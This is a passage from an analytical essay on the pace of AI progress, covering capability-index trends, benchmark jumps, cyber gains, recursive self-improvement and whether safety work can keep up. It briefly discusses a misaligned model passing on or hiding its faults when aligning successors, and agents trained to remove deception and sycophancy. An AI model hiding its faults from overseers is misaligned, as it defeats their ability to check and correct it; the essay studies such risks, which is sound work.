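The record of 2025 and 2026 could already contradict approximate continuity, but not Google DeepMind's premise about 2030. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements if they are not too large, frequent or general. Judging generality requires a measure of general ability, which no single benchmark provides. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and the best models often get nearly everything right within a year or two.

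### One scale for many benchmarks

Google DeepMind's safety team worked with Epoch to build such a measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that one number, *C*, can describe a model's capability and another, *D*, a benchmark's difficulty, so that

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took several benchmarks tie the scale together. If the same models get 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, the new test must be much harder, and researchers can compare a model that took only the old test with one that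 took only the new.

The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

The size of a point is still a modelling choice. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. Ho and colleagues found that a steady rise on their scale corresponds to time horizons that grow about 7.6-fold a year, so the same progress is linear on the index and exponential in time horizons. The index is better for judging whether one model stands far above its predecessors than for judging whether progress is linear.

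### The change of pace in 2024

To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores over time and estimated the breakpoint from the data. The break fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 of their units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of their alarm threshold of a doubling. On the public scale, these rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 90%, and its newsletter gave the rates as about 8 and 15 points.

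The faster pace then held for two years. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year since GPT-5. Another Epoch page gave Astra 167, a rise of nearly 16 points a year.

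That steadiness may have ended in November. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the rate since August 2025 would be about 19 points a year. But Epoch also changed its statistical method in November, and GPT-4's score on the chart is now 122, down from 126 in the September data. The new method may have stretched the scale, which would explain some of the apparent jump.

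A positive result from this kind of test is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. If the chance of a real acceleration were one in five and the test always detected it, only about 40% of positive results would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using a positive result as a prompt for further investigation.

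Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also supports the 2024 change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

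The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for those conditions. Epoch warned that the three measures that did show acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration that came with reasoning models was therefore less general than the ECI alone suggests.

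OpenAI's o1 was still the closest thing to a general jump in the recent record. In December 2024 it scored 142.7, against 135.2 for the best model of the older kind. The older models had been improving by 6 points a year, so this lead equals about 15 months of progress, although the uncertainty on the older model's score is large. Shah and colleagues had allowed for a jump of this kind.

### How big the steps are for one company

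Across the industry, the steps since then have been small. From August 2025 to June 2026, seven models set new ECI records, about one every six weeks. The largest step, 3.2 points by GPT-5.5 Pro, was equal to less than three months of progress at the usual rate. By this measure, no step in the period came close to being too large or too general.

But a safety team tests its own company's models, and their scores rise in bigger steps than the industry-wide record. The figures below come from Epoch AI's September data, and the last column shows how long each rise would take at 14 points a year.

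| Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases | Rise in ECI | Worth of usual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 5½ months | 7.2 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 5.0 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | 4 weeks | 3.7 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 days | 4.8 | 4 months |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. Fable 5 belongs to a different line from the Opus models, so Anthropic was probably developing them in parallel. A company can also test unfinished versions between releases. Still, if Google DeepMind had judged the safety of Gemini 3 Pro from tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have needed a safety margin that covered half a year of the industry's progress. That is larger than the industry's smooth curve implies, but still manageable.

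### Benchmarks that shot up

Progress on some individual benchmarks looks much more abrupt. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath set, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model in July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

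A score can rise like this without any jump in ability. If capability grows at a constant rate, the S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' formula will take a score from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, passing through 22%, 60% and 89% at equal intervals. The step from 22% to 60%, nearly 40 points, takes only three and a half months. The problems in Tier 4 are all very hard, so a model that becomes able to solve some of them will soon be able to solve most.

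Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, rose even faster. ARC Prize put the best model at 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. That is a startling rise for six months, but the July score shows that there was an intermediate stage, and 63% is not yet reliable performance. Shah and colleagues also note that smooth growth can look like a jump when researchers have only a few data points.

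The 62.7% came from the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that ARC Prize uses for every developer. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure. The same model produced both scores without any extra training, which is the elicitation problem that worried Shah and colleagues. This is also the clearest case in the 2026 record of a large gain from a very small increase in inputs, although it concerns only one kind of task.

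The gains in hacking matter more for safety. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had substantially exceeded the trend it had measured. In September OpenAI called Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and said it met the company's Critical threshold, its highest level of cyber risk. A company that had planned its defences by extending the Institute's trend would have had them ready too late.

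These improvements were narrow in Shah and colleagues' sense. Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Epoch also tested six models on its own staff's work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that top the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra. Narrowness is less reassuring for hacking, because a criminal using a model can supply the judgment it lacks.

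The record comes closest to failing the test of how often surprises occur. Notable surprises came in the spring, in September and perhaps in November, and two of them concerned hacking. Shah and colleagues did not say how many a year would be too many, but a surprise in a dangerous skill every few months may already be near the limit, since each one can require new tests, tighter access and stronger monitoring.

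### Jumps relative to what?

None of this settles whether capability jumped relative to its inputs, which is what approximate continuity is about. The inputs to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, are uncertain. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, the blogger guessed that much of the model's lead over its predecessors came from larger or better pretraining. The blogger could find no reliable compute figures for recent models, and estimated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that the company had used about 10²⁷ operations. That would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend but possibly far above Anthropic's own.

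The answer depends heavily on the missing compute figure. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability improves with more compute when developers leave their methods unchanged. On the ECI scale, their central estimate is about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a range of 7 to 11 across the models they studied. Eight months of progress at the usual rate is also about 9 points. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with ten times the compute of its predecessor, past scaling would predict the whole gain, and continuity holds. If it used only twice as much, compute would explain about 3 points and two months of ordinary improvement in algorithms about 1 more, so more than half of the gain would have come from other sources.

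Developers of the leading models do not publish the data needed to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three model families, all from Meta's openly released LLaMA series, and their estimate ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold saving in compute each year.

Published accounts are a poor guide to how much compute went into training a particular model. Epoch found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but this includes the cost of serving customers and running experiments, and a company can put an unusually large share of its chips into one model. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that the increase in training compute behind it might be too large to repeat.

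METR had better information when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI, and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that, by October, AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If METR includes other companies' models in the trend, the new rate falls to 1.4 times the old one. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

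Shah and colleagues count AI research labour as an input, so this acceleration need not be a jump under their definition. But nobody has a good measure of that labour, so a company can attribute almost any unexpected gain to it afterwards, which makes the continuity assumption very hard to disprove.

### The olympiad forecasts

The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano led to one attempt to test the competing views of progress with a forecast. Both estimated the probability that by 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests up to then.

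At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, failing only the last and hardest. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The contest's own markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

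The gold medal is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had found their views equally convincing should now favour his by about two to one. Neither had thought it likely. The forecast was also mainly about the speed of progress. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold that year, although they needed up to three days for some problems and people had to translate the questions into a formal language. This slightly weaker result came before the gold, as Christiano's theory predicts, but much sooner than he expected.

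### How a smooth average hides a threshold

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored at silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one mark short of gold. One more mark would have meant little difference in ability. Many practical thresholds work the same way, so a system can cross one while average performance continues to improve smoothly.

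The ECI combines more than fifty benchmarks, so a leap on one of them moves it very little. The all-or-nothing effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described can hide a threshold too, and it gets stronger as tasks get longer. In a cyberattack with 30 steps, where a single failure ends the attempt, the figures would be:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed before failing or finishing | Chance of finishing | Chance that at least one of 25 attempts finishes |
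|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4% | 66% |
| 95% | 15 | 21% | 99.8% |
| 98% | 22 | 55% | Almost certain |

Real attacks are messier, because steps differ in difficulty and a good model can recover from some mistakes. But a test that records only finished attacks gives almost no warning until the model succeeds at about 90% of steps. A test that counts completed steps shows the model's progress from 4 to 9 to 15 steps, which a safety team can extrapolate.

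The last column matters most for misuse. If the model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, an attacker who can try 25 times without getting caught goes from a 3% chance of success to a 66% chance. A benchmark that scores the steps separately would show a ten-point gain, which is unlikely to alarm anyone.

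## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

The first section's example of a surge in capability assumed that research input would double every month once AI took over the work. Whether that could happen depends on two effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find. Economists describe the balance between them with a short equation, and in 2026 researchers began to put figures from the AI companies into it.

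### The equation

Shah and colleagues took the equation from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, who took it from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

*A* is software efficiency, or how much a developer can do with a fixed amount of computing. If better algorithms let a company do the same work with half the compute, *A* has doubled. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of *A*. *I* is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra input helps at a given moment. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is lower, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder research gets as *A* rises, and *θ* (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

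Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of compute, *c*. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *I* equals *c* × *A*. Putting this into the equation and multiplying both sides by *A* gives

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If *λ* is larger than *β*, every improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, *A* grows at a steady exponential rate, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, and growth speeds up only if r is above 1.

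The table uses a *β* of 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length from one doubling to the next | 12% longer | None | 13% shorter |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 9.6 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 17 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 9 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

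Even with r at 0.83, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient within a decade, with no new chips and no human researchers. At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit within about eight times the length of the first, or just under four years. In reality, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so an r above 1 means that progress accelerates until something outside the equation stops it.

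The ratio r shows whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it does depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a *λ* of 0.4 and a *β* of 0.32 for software, which gives an r of 1.25. That is higher than the 1.2 in the table, but each doubling is only about 5% shorter than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes more than 18 times as long as the first one. Two forecasters could therefore agree on r and still disagree by years about how long people would have to respond.

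### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from computer chess, where the open-source program Stockfish has a detailed record of improvements. They estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it. Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) were above 1. Shah and colleagues say these results are not statistically significant, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers, 1.28 to 6.90, lies entirely above 1.

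Deciding what to count as research input is hard. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only the people working on the leading chess programs or everybody who works on game-playing software. If efficiency doubles four times while the narrow group doubles five times and the broad group doubles twice, the narrow count gives an r of 0.8 and the broad count gives 2. They hoped the data would show which count was right, but often no measure of research input predicted progress better than ignoring research input.

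Eth and Davidson (2025) were more confident. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, they concluded that once AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Both also contributed to the most prominent statement of this view, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

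Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Averaging the three areas gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, which makes each doubling 24% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

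This forecast starts from full automation, which has not happened. It also depends on an unusually high *λ*. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast. However, a review that Erdil and colleagues cite found that adding researchers usually brings strongly diminishing returns. If both exponents were half as large, r would not change, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The equation also predicts infinite progress about two months after the tenfold mark, so it is unreliable at that point. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

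Full automation could also bring a large initial jump, which the equation leaves out. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work, so OpenAI could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

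### Whether experiments hold it back

The equation treats thinking as the only input to research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates how much AI research could speed itself up, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. They add that holding compute fixed underestimates the speedup, since companies will keep buying chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments. If AI gave the company a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. They might make up for this by choosing better experiments, or by learning from small ones what will work in large models. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure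 how far research labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They accept that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow this way, and researchers have sometimes extrapolated successfully from very small experiments.

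Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms for early training improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, an algorithm might be useful only up to the size of the machine that runs it. In that case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop gaining from better software, however many researchers it had. Estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may also have needed larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because companies were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other methods.

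In practice, a company can buy more chips as better AI increases its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to work more slowly than the software one, since chips take time to make and install.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's figures come closest to showing the loop in operation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calls this work that Claude "leads". It acknowledged in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models rated the work.

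The share measures how the work gets done, not how quickly AI improves. By the same arithmetic as for Leike's automated researcher, giving Claude 26% of a fixed list of tasks would make progress about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the company gives Claude tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

According to a post by the blogger desty about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up a Claude model could achieve on one task of optimising code for training models rose from threefold to 52-fold in a year. A skilled human managed about fourfold. In real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next was better than the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November.

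A 52-fold speed-up is only possible if the original code is very inefficient. METR tried a harder case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500, so $10,000 would buy about 4% from human researchers. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and started them from a recent record. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions.

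*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, where the question is how much of the crop the robot can reach. An agent that clears the low branches produces a burst of progress, but that burst is weak evidence of how fast the work will go once only the high fruit is left. The speedrun result suggests that the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to how much Claude speeds up research on code that experts have already improved. Both results could change quickly if each new model can reach higher.

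Anthropic also checks whether its overall progress has sped up. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In a study the following month, METR came close to finding one, but only when it excluded other companies' models from the trend.

Even a sustained doubling would not show that the loop could run without outside help. In Yudkowsky's example, each unit of improvement leads to *k* more, and if *k* is 0.5, an initial gain levels off at twice its original size. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar idea with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A company could pass that point before anyone noticed faster progress. It could also progress very fast without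 passing it, for example because it had bought more chips.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. Two of the nine, Cunningham and Whitfill, work at METR and wrote in a METR note that they wanted to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. The paper tests for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would be enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion.

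They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point, which nobody knows. The third is how much capability rises with software efficiency. They estimate that making software e (about 2.7) times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points. The product therefore passes 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

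For comparison, they looked at the period since Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's best public model had gained 16 points by Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, though studies from early 2025 had not found a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become roughly eleven times as productive.

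The 9% figure is probably too high. The staff were judging their own productivity, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that labour is only part of research. One study attributed about a third of model costs to researchers' pay. If labour made up a third of research, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort by about 3% a point.

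The threshold could also be wrong. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, much less than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold to about 26%. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the optimistic estimate of where Anthropic already is.

An average over more than a year can also hide a recent change. If the first eight of the 16 points brought no gain in productivity and the last eight brought all of it, the recent return would be at least 17% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They conclude that the loop cannot currently sustain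 itself but could in the near future.

Chan and colleagues accept that result and add that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not a second measurement. They also expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, based partly on METR's fastest trend in time horizons. If that trend continues, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete research projects that take people months. The slower trends would put this later.

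Naam, who is sceptical of benchmark time horizons, judged in September 2026 that the feedback was far too weak to produce an explosion. He saw little improvement in OpenAI's agents on real research tasks, though the company's October figures were better. Todd took a middle position earlier that year, writing that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

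Naam, Todd and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research was not yet sustaining itself when they wrote. They disagree about how close it was, and only the companies could supply the disputed numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, so outsiders have to guess how much of the research effort a better model can increase.

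### Explosive progress in some skills only

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A self-sustaining loop needs to improve only the narrow ones, so it could happen even if Ord is right that AI will be slow to learn work whose results are hard to check. It could still improve broad capabilities if it found, for instance, a way for models to learn quickly from a few examples.

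The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient cuts the total by a quarter. Making it infinitely efficient only halves the total, and progress stops there unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely. A company could mistake a real but temporary acceleration for the start of the explosion.

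Google DeepMind assumes approximate continuity, but its plan allows for sudden gains if they are narrow, which is the kind a narrow feedback loop would produce. However, such a loop could quickly improve hacking skill, because a computer can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers now expect

Shah and colleagues (2025) needed to show only that a runaway loop was plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account, covering the possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Its authors include Legg and Albanie, and most are at Google DeepMind.

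Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive improvement and compare them with ways human abilities have grown. In the "genetic" kind, AI improves the code and design of its successors, including their chips. In the "memetic" kind, it produces papers, tools and training data that later systems can use. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its design. In the "cooperative" kind, AI agents specialise as people do, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues think the memetic kind may already be under way, but that groups of agents currently gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialising.

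They see two practical reasons why the loop might stall. First, a system can improve itself only if it can find out which changes are improvements. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won, but nobody has a test of general intelligence that gives rapid, detailed scores for abilities beyond the human level. Second, even very fast digital researchers have to wait for experiments, which tend to get larger, and for factories to make better chips.

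Genewein and colleagues worry less about research getting harder. Economists estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many more people takes decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They note that this slightly overstates the gain, because some of the growth comes from spending more. The comparison also covers only the thinking part of research, and extra AI researchers would not help much if experiments were the constraint.

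Genewein and colleagues do not say which outcome is likely. They point out that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up at first and then levelling off as obstacles build up, and that nobody knows where the obstacles will appear in AI research. They would like to find laws that predict the whole curve from its early part, but none exist yet. Without them, growth that is about to level off is hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

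## Whether safety work can keep pace with faster progress

If AI speeds up its own development, safety teams will have less time to prepare for each new ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hope to keep up by using AI to speed up safety research by about as much. Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher at OpenAI relied on this, and so does the middle stage of Bowman's *The Checklist* at Anthropic. Google DeepMind needs this speedup because its agenda assumes no limit on how fast AI can progress in calendar time.

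Shah and colleagues hope that safety research can keep pace because it shares many subtasks with capabilities research. Both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, so an AI that speeds up one should also speed up the other. They acknowledge that capabilities research could still speed up more. The shared subtasks guarantee an equal speed-up only if AI is also equally good at the work that the two fields don't share. If people still had to do 10% of capabilities research and 30% of safety research, AI could make capabilities research up to ten times as fast but safety research only about three times as fast.

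Like Leike, Google DeepMind considers bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Shah and colleagues point out that this requires an aligned model to start from. A misaligned model could pass on its faults or hide them, and every later generation would depend on its work. People therefore have to align the first model by methods they can check themselves, however much labour AI provides.

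### A fix that takes three months

Suppose a safety team needs three months to fix a fault in a model. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, as it roughly has in recent years, it rises about 1.3-fold in that time. If automated research made software progress ten times as fast, efficiency would double 3.75 times, rising about 13-fold before the fix was ready. By the estimates of Ho and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues, that 13-fold rise would add 10 to 17 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine to fifteen months of progress at the recent rate.

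How much AI helps the safety team depends on how much of the fix it can speed up:

| Part of the fix that AI makes ten times as fast | Time the fix takes | Rise in software efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 13-fold |
| Half | 7 weeks | 4.2-fold |
| Nine-tenths | 2½ weeks | 1.6-fold |
| All | 9 days | 1.3-fold |

Only the last row restores the original margin.

Nobody has observed a tenfold speed-up, but METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8 (Indian Express), and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If software efficiency is improving faster by the same factor, it now rises about 1.6-fold during a three-month safety fix. METR measured capabilities, so its estimate does not show whether Anthropic's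 safety fixes have also become faster.

METR's report also shows why a safety team should not judge its own speed by how productive its members feel. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Some staff probably overestimated the gain, and people still have to wait for experiments and for one another.

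### When the margins shrink

In Filan's interview with Albanie, they worked out how a safety team might keep up. The company checks that its safeguards will hold until research input has doubled, and starts preparing the next ones once input has grown 1.3-fold. By then, 38% of the doubling time has passed. If input doubles every year, the company has about seven and a half months left. If it doubles every month, the company has 19 days, and safeguards that take three months to prepare would be more than two months late.

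If progress were fast, the company would have to hand much of the safety work to AI. Albanie thought the difficulty of setting this up was one of the most likely reasons for a halt. He called it "highly plausible" that the lack of a strong safety case would hold progress back.

Google DeepMind's plan allows for stopping, so it depends less than it first appears to on safety work speeding up as much as AI progress. But the company has to recognise, perhaps within days, that its safety argument has become inadequate, so a misleadingly good argument would be more dangerous than none. It then has to act on that judgment while its rivals carry on.

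### AI researchers at work on alignment

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic explored whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping developers. In that experiment, Claude looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), tested whether Claude could correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and carrying out harmful requests hidden in clever wording.

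For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents could build on one another's results. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that a method got zero unless it improved every one. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents and banned them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

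For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the 28 people earned $150 an hour.

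The design of the comparison strongly favours the agents. They submitted about 150 methods for each fault and learned from every score, whereas people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The best of 150 noisy results will also look better than it is. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest having people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones.

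The fixes may also have made the models less capable. Anthropic wrote that the fixes worked without degrading the models' capabilities, but scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues designed their check to reject a method only when the fall was too large to be chance, usually more than 11 to 13 points. They say the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but doesn't show that capabilities are unchanged.

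### A small step in the handover

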